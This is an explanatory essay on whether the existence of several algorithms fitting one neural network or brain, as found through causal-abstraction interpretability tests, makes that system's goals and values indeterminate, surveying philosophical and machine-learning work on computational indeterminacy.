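# Does the non-uniqueness of algorithms make a mind's goals and values indeterminate?

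## Algorithms, goals and the question of what fixes them

People explain a complicated system partly by its algorithm, the step-by-step procedure it runs, and partly by its goals, which are what the procedure is for. Neither is directly visible in a brain or an artificial neural network (a web of simple numerical units whose connection strengths are set by training, so no programmer chose the procedure). Researchers therefore propose an algorithm and test whether it fits the system's workings. Sometimes more than one fits, which interpretability researchers, who study the insides of neural networks, call non-uniqueness. This raises the question of whether anything determines a system's goals if nothing determines which algorithm it runs.

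The problem arises even for a heating controller. Suppose the controller has a temperature sensor in each of two rooms and switches on their shared boiler whenever the readings, A and B, add up to less than 40 °C. On one account, it averages the two temperatures and heats if the average is below 20. On another, it calculates how far each room falls short of 20, adds the two shortfalls (counting a room that is too warm as a negative one), and heats if the total is above zero. Both accounts predict the same boiler behaviour for every pair of temperatures, because both conditions are equivalent to A + B < 40.

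Opening the box may not show which account is correct. It might contain a wire from each sensor and a third wire whose voltage tracks the sum. The third wire carries the average on the averaging account and the total shortfall on the shortfall account. Even if someone forces that wire to a different voltage, both accounts give the same prediction of what the boiler will do.

If one room is at 10 °C and the other at 30 °C, their deviations from 20 °C cancel and the boiler stays off. The controller has succeeded if we take its goal to be an average of 20 °C, but it has failed in both rooms if we take its goal to be 20 °C in each. This is a weak example, because the two accounts differ only in how they label some voltages, and many people would say they describe the same algorithm. But Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, discount such relabellings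 when they search small neural networks for rival algorithms, and they still find rivals.

### What it takes to run an algorithm

An algorithm is usually defined precisely as a causal model. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) define a causal model as a set of variables, each with its possible values and a mechanism that computes its value from those of its "parent" variables. Running the model means setting the inputs and computing the remaining variables from them. Intervening on it means replacing one variable's mechanism with a fixed value and letting everything downstream run as usual. A neural network is also a causal model, though a huge one, so we can intervene on its variables in the same way.

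Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, explain the resulting test with a network that adds three digits, x, y and z. The proposed algorithm first computes S = x + y and then outputs S + z. The hypothesis is that some location in the network stores S. To check it:

- Run the network on (1, 2, 3). It outputs 6.
- Run it on (4, 5, 6) and copy whatever appears at the proposed location.
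- Run it on (1, 2, 3) again, with the copied state pasted in at that location.

If the location stores x + y, the paste replaces 3 with 9, and the output should be 9 + 3 = 12. This swap is called an interchange intervention. When every intervention on the algorithm has a counterpart in the network with the same effect, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network.

One successful swap proves very little, as these same numbers happen to show. Suppose the location really stored y + z. The paste would bring in 11, and the output would be 1 + 11, which is also 12. Copying from (4, 5, 9) instead separates the hypotheses, since x + y predicts 12 and y + z predicts 15. Researchers therefore run many swaps and report the share in which the network's output matches the algorithm's. That share is the interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA:

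IIA = (swaps where network and algorithm give the same output) ÷ (swaps tried)

A network can do its task perfectly and still have an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) below 100%. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) gives an example of a small network that answers correctly on all four possible inputs but has an IIA of 81.25%. The algorithm has two intermediate variables, each tested on 16 ordered pairs of inputs, and six of the 32 swaps produce the wrong output. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) applies the same measure to a Llama language model, which is a much larger system.

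Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, ran the addition test on the small version of OpenAI's GPT-2 after training it to add three numbers without error. They compared algorithms that differ in which pair they sum first. The x + y version scored best in the middle layers, probably because the model processes text from left to right and has no access to z when it processes y. None of the three orders fitted perfectly. Only an algorithm that sums all three numbers in a single step, and so specifies no intermediate steps, scored perfectly at every layer.

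So far the example has assumed that a variable sits in one identifiable place. In trained networks the information is usually spread over many units. Before swapping anything, an experimenter needs an alignment map, a function that translates the network's internal states into the variables of the proposed algorithm. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder et al., 2025) requires this map to be reversible. The map re-expresses a layer's activity in new coordinates, the experimenter changes some of those coordinates, and the inverse map carries the result back into the network. The map can leave the units as they are, rotate the space they span, or bend that space in more complicated ways. With no limit on the bending, and under fairly mild assumptions, every algorithm for a task fits every network that performs it. Whether an algorithm is admissible therefore depends on the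 test of implementation, including the limits that test sets on the map.

### Where goals come in

The vocabulary for goals comes from a different literature, on machines that learn what people want. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes an agent in terms of a policy, a reward function and a planner. The policy, π, specifies what the agent would do in every situation, including those it will never meet. The reward function, R, scores each action in each state and represents the agent's goals. The planner, p, turns a reward function into a policy and contains all the agent's reasoning, including its biases and mistakes. A planner and a reward function are compatible with a policy when p(R) = π.

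The split matters because different pairs of reward function and planner can produce the same actions. A smoker who keeps buying cigarettes may want them and plan well, or want to quit and plan badly. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that behaviour alone cannot rule out any reward function.

A utility function is a numerical ranking of outcomes that represents an agent's preferences. Only the ranking matters here, so adding 5 to every number, or doubling them all, doesn't change the preferences it represents. A value attribution is any statement that a system has a certain goal, preference or value, whether expressed as a utility function or in words such as "the model wants to please its users".

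Such statements may not be about the algorithm. The British neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels at which one can understand an information-processing device, and illustrated them with a cash register in *The Philosophy and the Approach*, the opening chapter of his book *Vision* (1982). The computational level covers what the device computes and why. A cash register adds because shoppers expect a bill to meet certain conditions: buying nothing costs nothing, the order of the goods makes no difference, paying for two piles separately comes to the same total as paying for them together, and a refund cancels a purchase. Together, these conditions define addition. The algorithmic level covers how the device adds, for instance by using Arabic numerals, starting from the rightmost digit and carrying. The physical level covers the wheels or transistors.

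Marr notes that even after the numerals are chosen, several algorithms can often do the same job. He puts the "goal of the computation" at the top level, above the algorithm, whereas *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) places interpretability at the algorithmic level. If an agent's goals are goals in Marr's sense, a dispute about algorithms might not affect them. But a cash register's purpose is the shopkeeper's, and it is open to question whether a brain's goals belong at the same level.

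### Missing evidence and missing facts

Two algorithms may fit the evidence equally well because nobody has done the right experiment, or because there is no fact about which one is correct. The first is called underdetermination and the second indeterminacy, and it is important to distinguish them.

In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination* (2009), you spent $10 on apples at $1 each and oranges at $2 each. From this I can tell that you did not buy six oranges, but you might have bought one orange and eight apples, or two oranges and six apples. My evidence underdetermines the answer, but there is still an answer, which I could find by looking in the bag. In vision science, Marr and Tomaso Poggio proposed two algorithms for how the brain matches the images from the left and right eyes, both serving the same computational theory. Experiments on human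 perception then counted against the earlier algorithm and favoured something like the later one.

Whether a man with thinning hair is bald can be indeterminate. Even if we knew exactly how many hairs he had, it might be neither true nor false that he is bald, because the word "bald" has no exact cutoff.

It can be hard to tell which situation we are in. Méloux and colleagues bring up the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which posit different underlying entities but make identical predictions, so no experiment can distinguish them. Someone could conclude that there is no fact about which is true, or that one is true and we will never know which. Even a permanent gap in the evidence amounts to indeterminacy only if there are no facts beyond the evidence, and that claim needs a separate argument.

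The issue is sharper for neural networks than for brains. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues note that researchers can measure and set every internal quantity of a deep learning model exactly. If two algorithms still fit the network equally well after that kind of access, the tie can't be due to a missing measurement of the network's present state, as it usually could be with a brain.

### The argument

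With these terms in place, the case for indeterminate goals goes as follows.

1. Several algorithms fit one system.
2. No further fact selects one of them as the algorithm the system runs.
3. A system's goals are features of its algorithm.
4. The algorithms that fit the system differ about its goals.
5. So the system's goals are indeterminate.

The conclusion needs every premise. If (1) is false, there is a single algorithm, and whatever goals it contains are the system's goals. If (2) is false, one of the candidates is the real algorithm, so the system's goals are definite, like the fruit in the bag, though people may not know what they are. If (3) is false, the algorithm could be indeterminate while something else, such as the policy, determined the goals. If (4) is false, the choice of algorithm makes no difference to the goals, just as an adding machine aims at the same total whether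 it starts with x + y or with y + z.

An experiment by Méloux and colleagues gives some support to premise (1). They trained a tiny network on XOR, the function that is true when exactly one of two inputs is true, and found that two different algorithms both achieved perfect IIA. In support of premise (3), Geiger, Harding and Icard hold that what an internal state represents depends on which algorithms the system implements. If having a goal means representing some outcome as the thing to bring about, then a system's goals also depend on which algorithms it implements. Premise (4) is about particular algorithms in particular systems, so it could easily hold for one system and fail for another.

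There are four main positions. Those who think goals are as indeterminate as the algorithm accept (1) to (4) and the conclusion. Those who think behaviour fixes goals deny (3), because they tie goals to the policy, and a system has only one policy however many algorithms fit it. Those who think causal structure fixes a human utility function deny (2), because they think the causal organisation of a brain favours one algorithm over its rivals. Those who think meaning and generalisation select an algorithm also deny (2), but they look for the deciding fact in what internal states represent and in how the system handles inputs nobody has tried.

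The answer matters in at least three areas. The most familiar is talk about an AI model's goals. Developers say that a model wants to be helpful, or wants a high score, and use such statements to predict what it will do in new situations. If the model's goals are indeterminate, those predictions need another basis.

A second case is the proposal to define a utility function from the workings of a human brain and have a machine act on it. If the brain fits several algorithms with different utility functions, this definition does not pick out one function to maximise, and two machines built to the same specification could work towards different outcomes.

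The third is auditing, in which investigators examine a model and report what objective it pursues. An auditor can get this wrong by missing evidence. But if all four premises hold for the model, two auditors with the same access and the same tests could report different objectives without either making a mistake.

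## How one system can fit several algorithms at once

Premise (1) is that several algorithms fit one system. An extreme version is that every object runs every program. The philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle both argued for something close to this around 1990. If they were right, premise (1) would be true of brains and neural networks, but only because it would be true of every object, including rocks.

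### Rocks and walls

Putnam's argument is in an appendix to his book *Representation and Reality* (1988), and Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, takes it apart step by step. A finite-state automaton is an abstract machine with a fixed list of states and a rule for which state follows which. Putnam's example simply alternates between two states, A and B. His case that a rock runs it from 12:00 to 12:07 goes like this:

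- The rock's exact physical state never repeats, because radiation and gravity from outside keep changing it slightly.
- Call the states it passes through in the first minute s1, those in the second minute s2, and so on up to s7.
- Define a as "s1 or s3 or s5 or s7", and b as "s2 or s4 or s6".
- Match a to A and b to B. Over seven minutes the rock goes a, b, a, b, a, b, a, just as the automaton does.

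Putnam's recipe works for any automaton without inputs and any object whose states don't repeat. For automata with inputs and outputs, he claimed only that an object implements the automaton if it has the right input-output behaviour, whatever happens inside it. A rock doesn't have that behaviour, so it doesn't qualify.

Searle (1990), in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, claimed that the wall behind him was running WordStar, a word processor, because some pattern of molecule movements in the wall has the same structure as the program. He conceded that a tighter definition of computation could probably block this result. His deeper objection was that a voltage counts as a 1 only because somebody treats it as a 1, so 0s and 1s are not physical features like mass. He thought a tighter definition would not change that.

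Chalmers replies that the rock counts as running the automaton only because Putnam matched its states to the automaton's after the fact. To run an automaton, a system must be one that would move to state b if it were in state a, however it got there. If a cloud had passed over at 12:03, the rock might have entered a state outside all seven groups. The matching also leaves out any state of the automaton that does not occur during the seven minutes.

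These defects are fairly easy to repair. An object with a clock (a part that steps reliably through a sequence) and a dial (a part that stays wherever someone sets it) meets the stricter definition for every automaton without inputs. Automata with inputs are harder to implement, since each state must lead to the right successor for every possible input. But an object that also records its inputs can implement them, because each input history leaves it in a different physical state, which we can label with the automaton state that history would have produced. For example, if we add a dial and an input record to a device that always outputs zero, it implements an automaton that checks whether each number it receives is prime and then outputs zero regardless. Chalmers calls this counterintuitive but thinks we have to accept it.

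His solution is to require more structure. In a combinatorial-state automaton, a state is a list of substates, [S1, S2, …, Sn], and a rule determines each substate's next value from the current list and the inputs. To implement the automaton, a system needs a separate physical region for each substate, and the regions must follow the rule from every combination of values, including combinations that never occur in practice. Ten regions with two possible values each have 1,024 combinations. Very few objects have the structure that a complex automaton requires, and there is no reason to expect a rock to have it.

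Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, rejects the view that unrealised possibilities should matter. He defends a weaker claim than Putnam's, that over a finite period every open system implements the *trace* of an automaton, meaning the sequence of states the automaton goes through on one run. Interpretability researchers have in effect taken Chalmers's side, since an interchange intervention can put a network into a combination of states that it may never reach by itself.

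Chalmers's definition rules out a system running every computation, but the philosopher Oron Shagrir objects that a single system can still implement several automata at the same time. He argues that this undermines the idea that running the right automaton is enough for having a mind. Chalmers grants that some systems perform more than one computation and does not find this alarming. So a modest form of premise (1) still holds after his answer, and the cases that support it are much less exotic than Putnam's rock.

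### One gate, two functions

Fresco, Copeland and Wolf (2021), in *The indeterminacy of computation*, describe an electrical gate with two inputs and one output. Each of the three carries either a low voltage (0.2–0.7 V) or a high one (1.0–1.5 V), and the output is high only when both inputs are high. To see what the gate computes, we have to decide which voltage stands for "true" (T) and which for "false" (F).

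| Input 1 | Input 2 | Output | If high is true: AND | If high is false: OR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| low | low | low | F, F → F | T, T → T |
| low | high | low | F, T → F | T, F → T |
| high | low | low | T, F → F | F, T → T |
| high | high | high | T, T → T | F, F → F |

Nothing about the gate itself favours either column, so Fresco and colleagues conclude that it is indeterminate whether the gate computes AND or OR. Some functions, such as NOT, avoid this problem because swapping true and false throughout gives back the same function. These make up a quarter of the logical functions with two inputs, but only one in 65,536 of those with five. These figures treat all functions as equally likely, which they surely aren't in a brain, but they count against the idea that only tiny systems have the problem.

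The same paper describes a system with three voltage ranges. Its output is low when both inputs are low, high when both are high, and in the middle range otherwise. If we want to describe the system with only two values, and we agree that low is 0 and high is 1, we still have to decide whether the middle range counts as 0 or 1.

| Inputs (either order) | Output | Middle counts as 1: OR | Middle counts as 0: AND |
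|---|---|---|---|
| low, low | low | 0, 0 → 0 | 0, 0 → 0 |
| low, middle | middle | 0, 1 → 1 | 0, 0 → 0 |
| low, high | middle | 0, 1 → 1 | 0, 1 → 0 |
| middle, middle | middle | 1, 1 → 1 | 0, 0 → 0 |
| middle, high | middle | 1, 1 → 1 | 0, 1 → 0 |
| high, high | high | 1, 1 → 1 | 1, 1 → 1 |

Papayannopoulos, Fresco and Shagrir argue in *On Two Different Kinds of Computational Indeterminacy* that philosophers have conflated two problems. Indeterminacy of grouping concerns which physical states count as the same state, as with the middle range. Indeterminacy of interpretation concerns what the grouped states stand for, as with the two-voltage gate.

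Arithmetic has indeterminacy of interpretation too. A device that turns 2 and 3 into 5 is an adder. If each number x stands for 2 to the power x, the same device turns 4 and 8 into 32, so it is a multiplier. Slide rules work on this principle. Fresco and colleagues give a biological example, a locust neuron that responds to objects on a collision course with the insect. The neuron's cell body adds its inputs or, if those inputs are logarithms, multiplies the numbers they represent. If anything settles which operation it performs, it is something outside the cell body, such as what the neighbouring structures do.

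Grouping and interpretation bear differently on premise (2). The three-range system can be completely described in terms of low, middle and high, and both two-valued readings follow from that description. One could reasonably say that the system computes the three-valued function and that AND and OR are two rough summaries of it. Papayannopoulos and colleagues attribute roughly this view to the philosophers Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Joe Dewhurst. Swapping true and false is harder to deal with, because we can't learn what the voltages stand for by describing them more finely. Gualtiero Piccinini looks for the deciding fact in how the system interacts with its surroundings, and Shagrir in the content of the states. If either of them is right, premise (2) is false. Others, including Frances Egan, say that the choice depends on what scientists want to explain, which fits premise (2) much better.

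### Counting algorithms in small networks

Rival descriptions of a gate can look like wordplay because a gate is so simple. Méloux and colleagues looked for rival descriptions of trained networks, choosing networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example computes XOR and has two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output.

There are several ways to compute XOR. One is to check that at least one input is true but not both: (A or B) and not (A and B). Another is to check separately for each case where exactly one input is true: (A and not B) or (B and not A). The two methods use different intermediate variables, so they are different causal models.

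The team searched in two directions. Starting from the network, they tested every circuit that could be made by deleting neurons and connections, and found 85 that still computed XOR perfectly. They then listed every way of assigning logic gates to each circuit's neurons that was consistent with the neurons' activity, and found an average of 535.8 per circuit. Starting from the algorithm, they took only two candidates and tried every way of locating their variables in the network. This gave 159 mappings with perfect IIA, not counting any contained in a larger mapping.

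The three-range system helps explain why there are so many readings. A neuron that adds two inputs, each 0 or 1, has an activity of 0, 1 or 2. It is an OR gate if we count only 0 as "off", and an AND gate if we count both 0 and 1 as "off". Many neurons in a circuit allow a choice of this kind, and the choices combine to give many readings of the whole circuit.

The 159 mappings are weaker evidence for premise (1) than they seem, because Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm in two places as two incompatible explanations. That makes sense for explaining how a network works, but location alone would presumably not affect what a system wants. The support for premise (1) comes from the earlier, simpler result that both candidates scored perfectly.

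They then repeated the searches on networks trained on various logic gates, with hidden layers of two to five neurons:

| | Narrowest networks (median) | Widest networks (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Readings of circuits | 38 | 910,000 |
| Perfect minimal mappings | 8 | 3,700 |

Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one mapping, and none had exactly one circuit reading. The circuit figures are underestimates because the team skipped the densest circuits to keep the search manageable.

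Training one network on several gates at once had the opposite effect. The number of explanations fell as the number of gates rose from one to four, then showed no clear change. The team had expected a fall because a network trained on more gates has less spare capacity. These opposing effects make it hard to extrapolate to a large language model, which is far wider than these networks but also does vastly more.

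Researchers can't search a large network exhaustively, but they can still look for counterexamples to uniqueness. Méloux and colleagues trained a bigger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s and searched only its last few layers, where they found 3,209 valid circuits. Any valid circuit in the earlier layers could continue into any of these, so the full network has either no valid circuits or at least 3,209.

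Several groups studied this question in language models in 2026. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) examined Pythia, a family of open language models, at sizes up to 1.4 billion parameters. When the researchers varied the inputs but kept the task the same, their search found circuits that differed in structure but were interchangeable. As the title suggests, this is better evidence for spare copies of one mechanism than for rival algorithms. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) instead varied seven choices that an analyst has to make, and found circuits that were not interchangeable. The model might support several different accounts, or some of the analyses might just have been poor.

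There is also a theoretical reason to expect many circuits. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that several circuits with little overlap can reproduce the same behaviour. A large model has so many possible sets of connections that some are bound to add up to nearly the same result, and if the model favours its answer by a clear margin, the small difference doesn't change the answer. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected neuron groups in three families of language model. It found that alternatives were common when the model was unsure and less common when it was confident, which is the opposite of what this reasoning might lead one to expect. The two results don't strictly conflict, because they concern different kinds of circuit, but they suggest that ties between circuits may be less frequent where a model has a firm answer.

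Networks can behave identically on a task but work differently inside. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) describes 30 recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time, trained to track whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even. All 30 were perfectly accurate, but the smallest group of units that reliably carried the answer had two units in 10 networks, three in 19 and four in one. This variation between networks doesn't support premise (1), because each network could still have a single correct description.

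### When every algorithm fits

The searches by Méloux and colleagues tied each variable to particular neurons. Sutter and colleagues instead put no limit on how complicated the alignment map can be. Their Theorem 1, the source of the earlier claim that every algorithm for a task then fits, needs five assumptions:

1. One could in principle list the possible inputs one by one, as with all finite texts.
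2. Different inputs never produce the same state in any layer.
3. For every layer and every output, some state of that layer leads to that output.
4. The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables in the order the algorithm computes them.
5. The network solves the task.

The result depends mostly on assumptions 2 and 3. Suppose the algorithm has a variable V. Every input leaves a distinct state, so the state determines which input the network received and therefore what value V should have. The map can be defined to store that value in its own coordinate. When an experimenter swaps the value in that coordinate, the inverse map has to convert the result back into a network state. Some state always leads to the output that the algorithm predicts, so the inverse map can be defined to return that state.

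The map now performs all of the algorithm's computation, while the network only stores its input and turns the final state into an output. This closely resembles Chalmers's device with an input record, which implements the prime-checking automaton without checking whether any number is prime. If every algorithm passes the test, passing is no evidence that the network runs any particular one.

Sutter and colleagues compare the construction to extreme overfitting because it needs perfect information about the network. The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone could learn it from limited data or that a learned map would work on new inputs. This matters to those who think generalisation determines which algorithm a system implements.

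The team's experiments show that training can find such maps in practice. One task is to say, given four objects, whether "do the first two match?" and "do the last two match?" have the same answer. The algorithm works out both answers and then compares them. With a sufficiently flexible map, this algorithm achieved over 80% IIA on untrained networks with random weights, where chance is about 50%.

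The other task uses sentences such as "Anna and Tom went to the shop. Tom gave a coin to", where the right continuation is "Anna". The proposed algorithm stores the order of the names and uses it to pick the correct one. On untrained Pythia models of every size tested, it reached 100% IIA. These random networks do not satisfy assumption 5, so the problem also occurs where the theorem does not apply. But an algorithm for the matching task that only copies the first object stayed at around 50% even with flexible maps, probably because the maps were still too small.

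None of these tasks involves anything the network could be said to want. The rival algorithms differ in which logic gate comes first, or in whether a network stores a comparison or an object. These examples bear on premises (1) and (2), but leave open whether rival algorithms ever involve different goals, which is premise (4).

The obvious remedy is to restrict the map. When Sutter and colleagues allowed only linear maps, which here can rotate the space of neural activity but not bend it, the test regained much of its discriminating power. On the matching task, accuracy with linear maps dropped sharply in the network's third layer, whereas flexible maps had scored almost perfectly in every layer. In the largest Pythia model they tested, the linear score rose during training roughly in step with the model's own ability, and was nearly perfect only at the end. But linear maps sometimes scored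 higher than the model itself, so they too may have been doing part of the task. The team also admits having no formal argument for preferring linear maps.

The restriction to linear maps would be easier to justify if networks were known to store their variables linearly. Geiger and colleagues mention small recurrent networks that clearly don't, but as of 2025 they knew of no pretrained large language model that held a causal variable in a non-linear form. This gives the restriction some support, though researchers who search mainly with linear maps are unlikely to find exceptions.

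Some changes to the map leave the algorithm the same. In *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) start with an algorithm that already fits, with each variable computed from its own block of coordinates. They show that the algorithm is guaranteed to stay intact under any reversible recoding within a block, and under any reshuffling of coordinates in which the labels move too. Any change outside this class breaks at least one algorithm that could have fitted those blocks. This result helps to distinguish rival algorithms from one algorithm in different notation. But it takes the blocks as given, so it cannot decide between algorithms that divide the network into different blocks.

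Restricting the map to linear functions does not exclude every false match either. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical language model that correctly writes "the key is" and "the keys are". The paper adds a neuron whose activity depends on whether the subject is a man or a woman. The neuron has no connections to anything later in the model, so gender cannot affect the verb. Let g be this neuron's activity, −1 for a man and +1 for a woman. Let n be the activity that controls the verb, with "is" below zero and "are" above it. Suppose two sentences both have a singular subject and n = −0.5. The map replaces n and g with u = n + g and v = n − g, and the experimenter swaps only u.

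- The sentence about a man has u = −1.5 and v = 0.5.
- The sentence about a woman has u = 0.5 and v = −1.5.
- The man's sentence with the woman's u has u = 0.5 and v = 0.5. Converting back, n = (u + v) ÷ 2 = 0.5, and the model writes "are".

Someone testing the hypothesis that the model gives women plural verbs would count this as a success. The map has linked a direction that only registers gender to one that controls the verb. The researchers call the result a parasite feature, and they prove that such features exist under fairly mild conditions for linear maps and under stricter ones for pure rotations. They also found the gender-to-verb feature in a real Pythia model without adding a neuron.

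Their more worrying example tests a hypothesis that a researcher might well believe: that Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta, stores whether to carry a one when it adds two-digit numbers, which it does with over 99% accuracy. If so, taking the "no carry" state from 18 + 11 and pasting it into 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 81. The team had failed to find a state that behaves this way using rotations alone, but found one in just two dimensions using a map with slightly more freedom. When they deleted those two dimensions, the model still got 98.8% of its sums right, compared with 99.1% before. This is strong evidence that the model was not using that state to add, though it is not conclusive, because language models can sometimes compensate for missing parts.

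The deletion test matters for premise (2) because it shows that an algorithm can pass the swap test and still be a poor account of what the network does. At least some apparent ties between algorithms therefore exist only because we lack evidence. But nobody has shown that only one algorithm would remain after all the reasonable tests, even for the small XOR network.

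## The view that goals are as indeterminate as the algorithm

If several algorithms still fit a brain or a network after every reasonable test, one response is to accept the rest of the argument and conclude that its goals are indeterminate too. On this view, a physical system goes through a single sequence of physical states, and algorithms are descriptions that people apply to it. If goals belong to those descriptions and no physical fact favours one description, then no physical fact favours one set of goals either. The writers who have done most to support the first two premises don't accept this conclusion about people, and their replies show what one has to accept to avoid it.

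### One physical process, many computations

Hemmo and Shenker (2022), in *The Multiple-Computations Theorem and the Physics of Singling Out a Computation*, try to give premise (2) a basis in physics. A system's microstate is its exact physical condition, down to the last particle. A macrovariable is a partial description of that condition, such as the voltage on a wire, and it sorts the possible microstates into groups, which can be done in infinitely many ways. To say that a machine computes something, we need to know how its microstate changes over time, and we need a value assignment, which is a choice of one sorting with its groups labeled 0 and 1. The laws of physics specify how the microstate changes, but they don't determine which value assignment to use.

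The multiple-computations theorem is much more modest than Putnam's claim about rocks. It states that some systems that compute carry out more than one computation during the same physical process. The proof is by example. Hemmo and Shenker (2019), in *The physics of implementing logic*, describe a device with two identical channels, each of which turns one of three voltage ranges (X, Y or Z) into another:

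| Input | Output | If X is 0, and Y and Z are 1 | If X and Y are 0, and Z is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | Y | 0 → 1 | 0 → 0 |
| Y | X | 1 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| Z | X | 1 → 0 | 1 → 0 |

The channel flips its input on the first value assignment, so we can always work out what the input was. On the second it always outputs 0, so the input is lost. Hemmo and Shenker hold that the device really does both. The three-range description isn't physically privileged either, because X, Y and Z are themselves only one way of sorting the microstates. This is a problem for anyone who replies, as with the AND/OR device, that the three-range description is the true one and the others are rough summaries.

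This position is hard to reconcile with Landauer's principle, which most physicists accept. According to the principle, erasing a bit must give off a minimum amount of heat, while flipping one need not. If the device performs both computations, the principle implies both that it must give off this heat and that it need not. Hemmo and Shenker take this as evidence against the principle, but a reader who trusts the principle could take it as evidence that the two computations aren't equally real.

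### Why inputs and outputs may not help

Hemmo and Shenker argue that a brain's surroundings don't settle what it computes. Muscles might seem to settle it, because they respond to some features of nerve activity and ignore others, but muscles have many macrovariables too. Electrical forces link one feature of the muscle to one feature of the nerve, and gravity links a different pair. To prefer the electrical pair, we would need a reason to care about that feature of the muscle, and the same problem arises if we include more of the environment.

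We could instead stipulate which inputs and outputs count. This argument follows Putnam, who labelled the states in between after the fact, as he did with the rock. If a machine receives the string 111111 at 12:00 and prints 11 at 12:07, we can label its intermediate states to match any program that would do the same in seven steps. The machine therefore runs any program whose behaviour it matches. In that case, "it runs an algorithm that wants water" means only "it behaves as if it wants water". This is behaviourism, the doctrine that mental states are just dispositions to behave.

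The collapse into behaviourism depends on how freely we can label physical states as computational states. Hemmo and Shenker assume a "simple mapping" account of computation, which requires only that physical states line up with the program's states in the right order. Under Chalmers's stricter test, which requires a separate physical region for each part of the program's state, two machines can behave identically and run different programs. The modest theorem still holds under stricter tests, but it shows only that some systems have rival computations, not that a system's inner workings are irrelevant.

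Hemmo and Shenker avoid this conclusion by denying premise (3). They identify each kind of mental state with a particular macrovariable of the brain, so wanting water would be a physical feature that is either present or absent, whatever computations accompany it. A machine would need that same physical feature to want water, and running the same algorithm as a thirsty person would not be enough. This is a serious drawback for anyone who hopes to talk about the goals of people and of AI models in the same sense.

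### Thinking of a number

The physicist Ovidiu Cristinel Stoica (2023), in *Does a computer think if no one is around to see it?*, extends the ambiguity from what a computer does to what it is thinking about. Stoica considers a program that keeps its input in memory, on a computer whose clock never returns to an earlier reading. Runs on different inputs then never pass through the same state. We can therefore relabel each state in the run on input 5 as the matching state in the run on input 9, and vice versa. Each state still leads to the correct next state, so the relabelled machine follows the same program, and by this standard the run on 5 is equally a run on 9.

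In one example, two friends want to share three 5¢ coins, two 10¢ coins and a 25¢ coin equally. A program checks only the split in which one friend gets everything, and finds a difference of 60¢. We can work out the result for any other split from this one, because handing over coins worth m¢ changes the difference to 60 − 2m. Handing over the 25¢ coin and one 5¢ coin gives a fair split, since 60 − 2 × 30 = 0. Stoica concludes that the program had checked all 64 splits at once, in encrypted form.

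It is hard to agree with Stoica, because the decoding rule contains the coins' values and does the subtraction itself. Sutter and colleagues found the same problem with unlimited alignment maps. Stoica admits that the decoding is equivalent to undoing the calculation and redoing it for another split, but argues that a rule applied in a single step only reinterprets the result.

The main thought experiment replaces the coin program with an AI on a server. The AI calculates a number for a client and adds a remark, such as that seven reminds it of Snow White. Many clients encrypt different requests with different codes, and the encrypted requests happen to be identical, so the server does the work once. Each client decodes the reply into a different number with a suitable remark. Stoica argues that there is no fact about which number the AI was thinking of. By the same method, someone could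 decode an AI trained on the history of our world as one trained on the history of the *Star Wars* universe. The argument extends easily to goals, since a stored target is also an item in memory.

Stoica argues that either a system with a mind has many contradictory minds at once, or minds are not computations. The first option resembles the view that goals are indeterminate, though it involves many minds with definite goals rather than one mind without them. Stoica chooses the second for a statistical reason. Most ways of decoding a brain would produce incoherent minds, just as most strings of letters are nonsense. If all these minds were equally real, you would almost certainly be one of the incoherent ones. Since your thoughts are coherent, Stoica concludes that your mind is probably not a computation.

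This argument assumes that no decoding is more correct than any other. Chalmers would reject most decodings because they don't match parts of the program to parts of the machine. Stoica replies that if computation required such matching, no computer could simulate a machine built differently from itself, and general-purpose computers would be impossible. That is a good reason not to require matching for simulation, but having a mind might still require it, a possibility Stoica leaves open.

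Goals are also harder to relabel than thoughts. We can decode a heating controller set to 20 °C as one set to 25 °C, but only if we also relabel the temperature of the room, and someone who can feel that temperature has good reason to reject the new label. Stoica points out that a computer can think between inputs or run on recorded ones, but this is a weaker defence of relabeling when the system is acting on a goal.

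### Three choices behind a desire

Percy (2024), in *Are algorithms always arbitrary?*, distinguishes three choices we make whenever we say that a physical system runs an algorithm. The paper is about consciousness, but each choice has a counterpart for desires. Imagine a smoker, Ana, who has given her cigarettes to a friend and told him to let her have two a day.

Meaning assignment is the choice of what a system's states stand for. The output 100 means a hundred in decimal and four in binary. Similarly, when Ana has a craving, the same brain state might stand for cigarettes, nicotine or no longer feeling tense. Her response to a nicotine patch could rule out some of these, so part of the uncertainty may just be due to missing evidence.

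Mechanism designation is the choice of which inputs and outputs to consider. In Percy's example, the hour hand of a grandfather clock divides half a day into 12 equal parts as it passes the numerals, but the moments when the two hands overlap divide the same period into 11. For a desire, we have to ask which part of the system has it. Ana wants to smoke if we judge by her hand, which reaches for the packet, but she wants to cut down if we judge by what she told her friend.

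Environment delineation is the choice of where the system ends. Suppose a laptop displays a maths question and a robot reads the screen and speaks the answer. For a blind user, the relevant algorithm includes both machines. Similarly, Ana would smoke 20 cigarettes a day if left alone, but Ana and her friend together form a system that limits itself to two. Whether "the agent" limits its smoking depends on whether the friend is part of it.

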